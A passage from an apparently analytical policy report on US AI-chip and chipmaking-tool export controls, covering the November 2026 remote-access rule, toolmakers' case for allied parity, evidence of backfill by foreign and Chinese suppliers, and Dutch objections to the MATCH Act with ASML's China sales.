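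The UAE gained further in July 2026, when BIS moved it into a group of closely trusted countries that includes NATO members. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that it was the first Arab state to join the group. The Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, its cloud business Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, could then buy AI chips without licences, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department cited Emirati help during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and investment in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. Neither reason concerns the security of chips, and the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to no multilateral export-control regime.

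### Renting chips instead of buying them

The end of the Diffusion Rule left open how Chinese companies could use American chips outside China. A developer in Beijing can rent H100s in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and software over the internet and download the trained model. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, and confirmed that view in 2014. Cloud companies built their compliance systems around that advice.

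Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally, but a Chinese company that could rent chips did not need to smuggle them.

Many in Congress thought the law had to change before BIS could control remote access. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to require licenses for it. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warned that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud providers' compliance work. The Senate did not pass the bill, but the administration went ahead with a rule in November.

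### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Its main new control covers data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to one that gives companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China access to more than 12 million TPP. The control also covers access by companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

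The threshold is fairly low. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides a 758th H100 to Chinese customers, which takes 95 standard eight-chip servers. National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five 72-chip racks. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 H100 servers draw only about one megawatt.

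Even so, a developer willing to wait could train a capable model while staying below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That would take about five months on 757 chips. But V3 dates from December 2024, and leading developers now train on far larger clusters.

BIS counts only the computing power that reaches Chinese customers, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s that rents 700 to them stays below the threshold. Splitting 2,000 chips among three connected sites does not avoid the threshold, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. Renting 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators might still avoid it, although training one large model across them would be awkward.

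Suppliers must now obtain a data centre's own checks on who its clients are and who owns them. If the operator refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The control also covers a client from another country, such as Japan, that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, it must apply for a licence itself. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

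BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS now argues that these words always covered a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. This is harsh after years of advice that renting was not an export. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new law. Congress could settle the matter by passing such a law.

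### Licences for South-East Asia, Brazil and the UAE

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS chose these countries because it believes chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach prohibited buyers. It can add other countries, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status.

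The UAE's position is less clear. The rule's summary names only the five countries, but Holland & Knight adds the UAE, with an exemption for deals that involve only preapproved entities. This seems to continue the July arrangement, under which everyone in the country except G42 and other approved companies needs a licence to buy.

South-East Asian governments have tried to avoid such restrictions by showing that they police the trade. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. Days before the November rule, its trade ministry said that Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls" (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed, a local company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Neither country escaped the licence requirement,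 while the UAE, which had more investment and military help to offer, did much better.

### Who gains from the exceptions

A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian or European competitor waits for approval. This exemption resembles the freedom that Microsoft and Amazon sought in the GAIN AI Act. It may be a result of lobbying, but BIS also has a security reason for it, because American officials can inspect and punish American companies more easily.

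The data-centre control still applies to American cloud providers that use the exception, as WilmerHale points out, so they cannot rent freely to Chinese customers. Oracle could import 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI developer.

The new rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries. A chip in an American data centre has never left the United States, so the rule does not cover renting it to a Chinese company. This gap is odd, because the rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese developers. It gives operators with spare capacity in the United States an advantage over those abroad, though strong American demand for chips may leave the US operators little to spare.

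Chinese internet companies also get an exception. If the exporter reports the arrangement, data centres may provide any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a user. The system must do nothing else. A Chinese shopping app could rent thousands of chips in Singapore to rank its products, but would lose the exception if it used them to write product descriptions. BIS will have trouble checking compliance from outside, because the same chips can do both jobs.

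### Stricter or looser than the Diffusion Rule

The November rule is looser on where companies may send chips and stricter on whom they may serve with them.

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a licence | Worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies | Countries covered before the Diffusion Rule, and the five added ones |
| National caps | About 50,000 H100s for each middle-group country | None |
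| Small orders | About 1,700 H100s per customer a year without a licence | No small-order exception |
| American operators abroad | Limits of 75 and 7 per cent for universal approval | No such limits |
| Renting to Chinese companies | No separate control | Licence from the 758th H100, including in allied countries |
| Weights of advanced closed models | Licence required | No control |

Poland and India clearly benefit, since they escape both the caps and the new country licences. Malaysia exchanges a cap for a licence requirement with no set limit, which could be better or worse depending on how officials decide on licences. Data centres in Germany or Japan, which the Diffusion Rule largely left alone, must now check whether their customers have Chinese owners.

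WilmerHale expects more companies to reach the new threshold of 12 million TPP than would have reached the old one of 26.9 million. The old threshold, though, applied to a year's shipments to one buyer, while the new one applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from restricted countries.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so companies will experience the November rule as a change from their practices in October 2026. Compared with those practices, the rule is stricter almost everywhere it applies. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also kept some of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

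### Who pushed for the November rule

The best-documented dispute over the rule was within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, which rents out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. Global News reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS had already credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from its own rule, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*.

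Work on the rule began before the scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed, which broke a few days before BIS issued the rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had described the drafting in late August. The scandal may have made the rule harder to stop, and it weakened Nvidia as an opponent. Two weeks after the rule came out, Nvidia supported writing the restrictions into law.

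Companies' influence on the details is harder to trace because BIS is still taking comments. Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Changing either could considerably alter the rule's effect. For instance, doubling the threshold would let a data centre provide about 1,500 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence.

### The AI developers' case for tighter controls

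Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' main constraint is computing power. They have talented researchers and can copy published methods, but they cannot quickly replace the best American chips. Better algorithms do not remove this disadvantage, because a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms to train a stronger model. If advanced AI has military uses, as BIS believes, a lead of even a year or two could matter. On this view, renting chips is as dangerous as buying them, so controlling shipments alone leaves most of the problem unsolved.

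The reaction in China gives this some support. Tencent's president conceded that the November rule would set Chinese developers back, which suggests that rented chips matter to them. Anthropic was also right about smuggling. When Anthropic described some of the methods in April 2025, Nvidia dismissed the accounts as "tall tales", but Huang has since acknowledged the smuggling.

The objection is that Anthropic profits from the controls it recommends. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers offer cheap models that compete with its own, and limiting their access to chips weakens that competition. Anthropic also buys a lot of computing power, so it benefits if more chips stay in the United States.

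This is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims against other evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong. The policy is meant to slow Chinese AI development, so any control that works will help American developers. Anthropic has also accepted some costs. It supported the Diffusion Rule even though the rule restricted exports of advanced closed models like its own. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which one of its executives said cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Controls also have support outside the industry, including an overwhelming House vote for controls on remote access.

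The objection is stronger when a rule limits buyers who are not Chinese. Anthropic wanted a lower limit on small orders throughout the middle group, which would have made smuggling harder but would also have delayed honest buyers in India or Brazil. The November rule has no small-order exception, so a start-up in Jakarta that wants its own advanced chips must now find a supplier willing to apply for a licence. In the meantime, it can rent chips from an American cloud provider.

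## The American toolmakers' case for binding their foreign rivals

Anthropic asks for controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, while American toolmakers, who would prefer fewer controls of any kind, ask for controls on their Japanese and European competitors. When only Washington bars the sale of a machine that others also make, the American company loses the order and a foreign competitor can take it, which trade specialists call backfill. The industry therefore asks for parity, meaning the same limits for every company that makes comparable machines.

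### One order under three rules

Suppose a Chinese factory wants to spend $100 million on etching machines, and an American and a Japanese toolmaker offer machines of about the same quality and price.

With no control, the Chinese factory splits its order evenly between the two companies. Under a US-only control, the Japanese company fills the whole order. Under a matched control, neither company may sell, and the Chinese factory cancels its expansion. Customers still want some of the chips it would have made, so a South Korean factory expands instead and spends $40 million, again split evenly between the two companies.

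| | American toolmaker sells | Japanese toolmaker sells |
|---|---|---|
| No control | $50 million | $50 million |
| Matched control | $20 million | $20 million |
| US-only control | nothing | $100 million |

The American company does best with no control, second best with a matched control that also binds its Japanese competitor, and worst with a US-only control. The Japanese company gains most from the US-only control and least from the matched one. The American company needs Washington's help to get a matched control.

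The American company would probably keep this ranking even if no demand moved to South Korea. It would then sell nothing under either control, but its Japanese competitor would still gain $100 million under a US-only control. If the competitor spends 15 per cent of its revenue on research, the order would fund $15 million of work on machines that the competitor can also sell in Taiwan or the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) similarly argued in comments to BIS that foreign competitors put what they earn from unilateral US controls into research that could erode American leadership.

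It is uncertain how much of the demand lost in China moves to other countries. In 2022 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that it "doesn't matter that much" if customers stop building in China, because they will build elsewhere. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said much the same. But the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that Chinese revenue was "particularly critical" to American companies. None of these statements is a neutral forecast, because executives want to reassure investors and lobbyists want to worry officials. If Wallace is right, a control that allies match costs the American company fairly little once the new factories are running.

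The example also leaves out Chinese toolmakers. Suppose one of them could fill $60 million of the order once the American and Japanese companies both had to withdraw, and no demand moved abroad. The American company would then have to weigh a Japanese competitor earning $100 million against a Chinese one earning $60 million and gaining experience it badly needs. Whether it preferred a matched control would depend on which competitor it feared more.

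Washington could also reach parity by dropping its own control on any machine that the Japanese company may still sell, which would restore the even split. The American company would earn $50 million this way, compared with $20 million under a matched control, so a request for "a level playing field" is not necessarily a request for stricter rules.

### What the industry has asked for

The trade bodies' requests mostly fit this ranking. The *Trade & Export Control* policy page of SEMI, the international association for chipmaking suppliers, calls for narrow controls that governments apply together.

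The Semiconductor Industry Association explains in more detail where the rules differ. By January 2024 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed on a common list of advanced machines that need a licence for China. But without a licence, American companies could not sell a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips even a machine that was on no list, or repair one that it already had. Companies from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel could do both. The association asked BIS to work "quickly and aggressively" to persuade allies to adopt

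- the same list of controlled items;
- the same exceptions;
- the same policy on granting licences;
- the same limits on particular buyers and uses;
- a "no undercut" rule, so that one government does not license a sale that another has refused.

These requests amount to the matched control in the example. In the same document, the association also asks for parity through looser American rules. In October 2023 BIS had told officials to presume approval for certain American tools if the applicant could show that a foreign machine did the same job. The association replied that this was not enough, because American companies still had to prepare thousands of applications and sometimes wait years for an answer, while their competitors needed no licence. It called the limits on uses and on American support "arguably unnecessary" now that the most advanced machines were on a common list. If BIS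 had agreed, American companies could have competed with Tokyo Electron for the same Chinese orders.

Several American toolmakers said in interviews for *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) that US rules on foreign-made goods were not stopping foreign companies from replacing them in Chinese factories. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for it. The study advises Washington to limit further unilateral controls and to offer allies incentives to join in.

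Reinsch and colleagues consider three routes to parity: extending US authority over foreign goods, pressing allies to tighten their rules, and cutting US controls back to what other countries accept. They think the last is politically very unlikely and doubt it would restore Chinese buyers' trust in American suppliers. They prefer a compromise that combines pressure and incentives for allies with some loosening of US controls, for example on tools for making memory chips and older 14- and 16-nanometre processors, where allies find the security case weak. Under such a deal, Tokyo Electron would face stricter rules and Lam looser ones.

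None of these bodies asks for an end to controls, so it is partly an inference that they would rank having no controls first. The Semiconductor Industry Association says it accepts the need to protect national security. But it asked BIS both to loosen controls on American firms and to tighten them on foreign rivals, as a company with the ranking in the example would.

The argument also appeals to politicians who want much less trade with China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, said that the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill to make allies adopt US limits on tools, would "create a level playing field for US and allied toolmakers", as Asianet Newsable's *US Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Close China Semiconductor Loopholes* (2026) reports. The bill would also restrict American companies further, although lawmakers have removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's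 Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (2026). Toolmakers could therefore get the equal treatment they asked for, but under stricter rules than they wanted.

### What the five toolmakers' sales figures show

The parity argument assumes that foreign companies take the sales that Americans lose. The most detailed figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published in October 2025. Over 11 months, the committee collected sales data from the five leading toolmakers. The five companies together sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, up 66 per cent from 2022. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about a quarter to 39 per cent.

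The committee then looked at "restricted" buyers, meaning Chinese companies on the Entity List, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits American investment. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million to buyers that were already restricted at the time of sale, about $1 billion, or 56 per cent, less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to such buyers and ASML sold $2.98 billion, and their combined sales to these buyers had more than tripled.

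The committee concludes that US controls have tilted the market against American companies. The direction of these figures supports that conclusion, but backfill can explain only part of the foreign increase. If $4.21 billion is more than three times the 2022 figure, ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. Even if they had picked up all the sales that the American companies lost, those sales would account for little more than a third of the gain. ASML, which has no American competitor in lithography, made about 70 per cent of the foreign sales. Tokyo Electron is a better test because it competes with the American companies. Its sales were large enough to include everything they lost, but the totals are not detailed enough to establish whether it took those sales.

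Some of the foreign increase comes from how the committee counts. The United States restricted the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, so the total excludes a machine that ASML sold to YMTC six months earlier but includes an identical one sold in 2024. As Washington adds existing customers to its lists, foreign sales to "restricted" buyers rise even if nobody changes supplier. The same effect should have raised the American figure, so the American fall is more telling than the foreign increase.

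A footnote in the committee's report seems to conflict with that fall. It describes American sales to buyers that were restricted at the time as roughly steady, with growth of 16 per cent over two years. The committee may have swapped two definitions in the footnote, since the main text gives the fall both in dollars and as a share of revenue.

The results differ under a second measure, which counts all 2024 sales to buyers that were restricted by February 2025, including sales made before the restriction. The figures below are shares of worldwide revenue and exclude Applied Materials, whose data used a different cutoff.

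| | Restricted at the time of sale | Restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and KLA | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

The American companies depended on this group of buyers about as much as their foreign competitors did, but made most of those sales before Washington restricted the buyers. Lam's sales to buyers already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to buyers restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer Chinese companies bought what the listed ones could not. Lam therefore replaced much of its lost business inside China, and American suppliers sold other Chinese buyers at least some of the machines that a US-only control had kept from the listed ones.

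A listing also did not always stop the sale. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, refused 22, and either returned the rest without a decision or had yet to decide. The $786 million includes any sales American companies made under such licences.

The committee took the companies' figures as accurate, and the companies' financial years end in different months. It did not look for illegal sales and alleges none. Data of this kind can show how much trade the rules still allow and how that trade changes after a listing, but not what a factory did with a machine or which supplier would have won the order without the control. Finding that out would require records of individual tenders, including the bids that American companies lost or never made. Reinsch and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the Commerce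 Department survey toolmakers to collect such records.

### A growing market and a rush to buy

American toolmakers' total sales to China kept rising as controls tightened. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), added up the revenue of the three big American companies from their financial reports. Their sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and the two leading Japanese toolmakers also did better in China than elsewhere. The RAND Corporation funded the study.

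This is strong evidence against the claim that American toolmakers had already lost the Chinese market because of the controls. It does not show that they kept their share of that market, because Allen compares regions, not American companies with foreign ones. If Chinese factories double their spending from $100 million to $200 million and the American share drops from 40 to 30 per cent, American sales still rise from $40 million to $60 million. Toolmakers described this pattern to Reinsch and colleagues, saying that their sales were growing, but by much less than if Chinese buyers had not been replacing American machines.

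Allen's CSIS study attributes most of the surge to stockpiling by Chinese factories, which expected stricter controls every year and bought machines before they needed them. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and of ASM, a separate Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had. A Lam executive described similar behaviour that August. The toolmakers gave the House committee another reason, which was that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, leaving the companies free to ship China its backlog of orders from 2021 and 2022.

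ASML's figures fit both explanations. China took 26 per cent of its immersion DUV machines in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from 36 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, the Hindustan Times (2026) reports. The years 2022 to 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what unmatched controls cost. Chinese buyers who feared future controls ordered early from every foreign supplier, including American ones, which hid any loss of market share until the rush was over.

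Trade statistics can also understate the toolmakers' sales to China. American exports of chipmaking tools to China fell from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage* (2024), a memo on what the controls cost American companies. But those figures count only equipment shipped from the United States, and the companies increasingly ship from abroad. Allen estimates that their equipment sales to China were 1.1 times American exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told him that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that covered only goods shipped from the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its biggest factory in Malaysia.

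This hurts American workers more than American shareholders. It also complicates the parity argument, because American companies could for a time avoid a US-only control by building the machine abroad. BIS has since closed much of that loophole by extending its authority over foreign-made goods and limiting what American citizens may do in China.

### Signs that buyers switched suppliers

The best statistical evidence of backfill comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent. Their share prices dropped by 2.5 per cent more than expected, which took $130 billion off their combined market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. They cut ties with the controlled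 customers but did not find new ones to replace them, in China or in allied countries.

Revenue and profits rose at foreign companies that sold to the same Chinese customers, as Reinsch and colleagues point out. This is close to what the parity argument predicts. The gain appeared even though the sample included some foreign firms that US rules were supposed to cover, which should have made it harder to find.

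The estimates, however, are averages across affected suppliers, not figures for toolmakers. They can be right even though toolmakers' Chinese revenue was growing, because a company can lose sales to listed customers and gain more from unlisted ones, as Lam did. The drop in share prices reflects investors' fears, and the American chip index later recovered. The industry warns of a spiral in which lost sales lead to less investment and then to weaker products, but affected companies kept their capital spending stable, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli nonetheless describe the losses as "collateral damage" to the companies whose technology the government wants to protect.

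Interviews help explain why customers switched. People in the industry told Reinsch and colleagues that some foreign toolmakers advertised their machines as free of American parts and warned Chinese buyers that Washington might cut off their American suppliers next. One Japanese company was removing American components so that US rules would not apply. Toolmakers usually keep service teams inside their customers' plants, and Dutch and Japanese engineers could stay in Chinese factories after Americans had to leave. An investor in YMTC told the *Financial Times* that the company preferred Chinese equipment if it worked, then equipment from any country except the United States.

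These accounts come mainly from companies that want the rules changed, and Reinsch and colleagues admit that public data are too thin to measure the shift. They cite an 82 per cent rise in Japanese exports of chipmaking tools to China in early 2024, but all toolmakers' sales to China were booming at the time. Some backfill almost certainly took place, since the New York Fed's results and the fall in American sales to restricted buyers both suggest it, but nobody has shown that it was large compared with the whole Chinese market.

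### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

American toolmakers may have more to fear from Chinese competitors than from Japanese ones. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Allen's CSIS study cites Bernstein's figure for 2023, which was 15 per cent. If the market had stayed the same size, foreign toolmakers' combined sales in China would have fallen by at least a sixth between 2021 and 2026.

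Other sources give much higher numbers. Reinsch and colleagues report that the share of tools made in China rose from 21 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023, and that local companies won 47 per cent of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders in the first eight months of 2023. Allen's estimate for that year is 9.6 per cent of spending. The figures probably differ because the sources count different things. In a count of tenders, one for a cheap cleaning machine counts as much as one for a lithography system that costs tens of millions of dollars. Bernstein's series is more useful for judging lost revenue, and it shows a substantial rise but no sudden doubling in 2023.

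The two CSIS studies disagree mainly about whether controls caused the rise. Reinsch and colleagues argue that the October 2022 rules changed how Chinese factories buy equipment. Chinese governments had wanted chipmakers to buy locally for decades, but chipmakers ignored them and bought the best machines available. After 2022, the chipmakers had a commercial reason to comply, and some companies said officials now gave factories a "white list" of approved domestic suppliers. Sales at Naura, one of the two leading Chinese toolmakers, grew by about 50 per cent in 2023.

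Allen's CSIS study dates the start of China's push for its own tools much earlier. A 2015 government plan called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for older production lines by 2020. YMTC began removing American technology in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant US controls applied to the company then, but it feared they would come, because Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE the year before. Research spending at the largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after 2022, though somewhat more slowly after. Allen accepts that controls made China want its own tools more, but he doubts that they made it much better at building them, since the later rules also took away foreign parts and expert help.

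He compares continued sales to selling China nuclear submarines in the hope that it would stop designing its own. China would buy them, copy them and keep designing its own. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that sales would end China's drive for self-sufficiency, which Reinsch and colleagues also expect to continue even if the US relaxes its rules. It does not answer the parity complaint, because a country that cannot buy American submarines cannot readily buy equivalent ones from Japan.

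### Which machines are worth matching

Matched controls would stop Japanese backfill but could leave more of the market to Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that controls on only the most advanced machines give a Chinese competitor a small market and little reason to invest, while controls that extend to ordinary machines give it a large market that justifies much more investment. Limits on servicing can have a similar effect, because a factory that cannot get its American machines repaired has to replace them. This reasoning applies to broad controls whether or not allies match them, which helps explain why the industry wants controls to be narrow as well as shared.

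The House Select Committee on the CCP draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that under limited controls, Chinese toolmakers can replace foreign machines one at a time in busy factories, where they learn what to fix. A broad ban by all the supplier countries would force them to develop every kind of machine at once, with fewer working factories to learn in. The committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have more state money than they can use.

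The disagreement depends on what holds Chinese toolmakers back. A broad matched ban would help them if they mainly lack customers, but hurt them if they mainly lack parts, skills and working production lines. The main obstacle probably differs by type of machine. Chinese companies already sell etching and deposition tools in quantity, so a matched ban on those tools would create customers for existing products. In lithography, the committee reported in 2025 that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine.

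American toolmakers, by contrast, would gain most from limits on Tokyo Electron, which competes with them in the product lines where Chinese suppliers are strongest. Limits on ASML would not remove a competitor and could reduce their sales. A factory needs lithography, etching and deposition machines together, so one that cannot buy more DUV lithography machines has less reason to order etching tools from Lam.

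## The Dutch and Japanese case for deciding their own controls

American toolmakers want Washington to bind their foreign competitors, which are subject to the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both governments already restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. They disagree with the United States over who should decide which machines to restrict, and over whether those machines should require a licence or be banned from sale to China. The dispute intensified in April 2026, when members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that the bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls before Washington could extend its own rules to their machines.

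### Security as a national decision

In the Netherlands, the minister for foreign trade is responsible for export controls, within rules agreed by EU countries. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, has a common control list, but a member state can add its own items on grounds of public security. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the minister, told the lower house of parliament in a letter that she would use this power to control ASML's most advanced immersion DUV machines (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She would have preferred a decision in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia could block it there.

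The government weighs chip exports against three aims it adopted in December 2020: keeping Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, avoiding strategic dependence on other countries, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Schreinemacher listed them in an earlier letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). Officials draw on reports from the Dutch intelligence services. The minister answers to parliament for the result, and would have trouble defending a licence refusal made only because Washington asked for it.

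That problem arose in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that American officials feared EUV technology had reached China. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, now the trade minister, replied for the government in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He agreed with a member of parliament that unproven allegations and foreign pressure must not steer Dutch controls, and said the authorities currently had no reason to take enforcement action.

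The Dutch government wants to decide its own export controls even when it agrees with the American restriction. In 2023 Washington began to restrict two older ASML immersion machines because they contain American parts, and Dutch members of parliament asked what that meant for their country's sovereignty. A year later the government imposed its own licence requirement on the same machines and copied the relevant American wording, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, so the main change was that The Hague now made the decision.

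### Licences instead of bans

Dutch officials judge each application by the machine, its capabilities, its buyer and its destination. Suppose two Chinese factories order the same immersion machine, one to make chips for car brakes and the other to make AI processors for Huawei. A ban would stop both sales, but a licensing officer could allow the car-chip sale and refuse the other. The car-chip factory would then have less reason to pay a Chinese company to develop a replacement. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the minister calls this approach "surgical" and says that export control is not an export ban.

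The officer must predict how a factory will use a machine for many years, which is difficult because a factory that truthfully applied to make car chips could later change its product. Chinese engineers have learned to make advanced chips on immersion machines by exposing each wafer several times, and IO+ reports that Huawei's Ascend chips are made this way. A Washington think tank estimates that Chinese-owned factories had obtained 343 immersion systems by early 2026, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*.

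Sjoerdsma also makes a legal argument. The MATCH Act calls for country-wide controls under which officials deny applications by default, whereas EU rules do not single out countries and require a decision on each application. The Dutch government has also told the Tweede Kamer that its chip controls apply to products, not to companies, so an American-style Entity List would fit poorly. The Dutch can still be strict under these rules, because they can refuse every application, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

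### Voluntary cooperation

Sjoerdsma accepts that sensitive technology should not end up where it could harm Dutch security. According to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, he told Bloomberg in June 2026 that keeping it away is "something that must happen on a voluntary basis". A government that has chosen a control has a reason to enforce it and to persuade its neighbours to join, while one that has given in to a threat may do the minimum and stop when the threat passes.

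The history of the Dutch list gives this some support. Schreinemacher doubted in 2023 that other EU countries would copy it soon, since few of them make such machines. But in November 2025 the EU moved some of the Dutch controls onto its common list, so every member state now requires a licence to export immersion DUV systems outside the EU, as ASML's *2025 Annual Report* notes. Meanwhile, Washington had dropped its AI Diffusion Rule after four months and suspended its rule on majority-owned affiliates as part of a trade agreement with Beijing.

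The Dutch controls were only partly voluntary. The Dutch government stopped the first EUV sale to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure, and its later steps followed American ones. The controls have lasted, but nobody knows whether the government would have adopted them without the pressure.

### How much ASML sells to China

ASML, Europe's most valuable company, reports that customers in China accounted for 29.1 per cent of its total net sales in 2025. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives a higher figure, 33 per cent, because it measures China's share of net system sales, which cover machines but not servicing and upgrades. ASML's servicing and upgrade sales to China can be estimated from the worldwide totals in its *Annual Report 2025*.

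| 2025 | Worldwide | China's share | Sales in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | €24.5 billion | 33% | about €8.1 billion |
| Servicing and upgrades | €8.2 billion | about 17% | about €1.4 billion |
| Total | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | about €9.5 billion |

China's share of ASML's servicing revenue is lower because much of that work is on EUV machines, which China does not have. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) applies 33 per cent to total revenue, which overstates ASML's Chinese sales by about €1.3 billion.

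China's share has fallen since, partly because ASML is selling so much elsewhere. China bought 19 per cent of ASML's machines by value in the first quarter of 2026, 14 per cent in the second and 23 per cent in the third. ASML expects about 20 per cent for the year. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* describes this as a share of total sales, which ASML forecasts at €44 billion to €45 billion. On that basis, sales to China would be almost €9 billion, not far below 2025. They would be smaller if the 20 per cent refers only to machines, as Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* reports.

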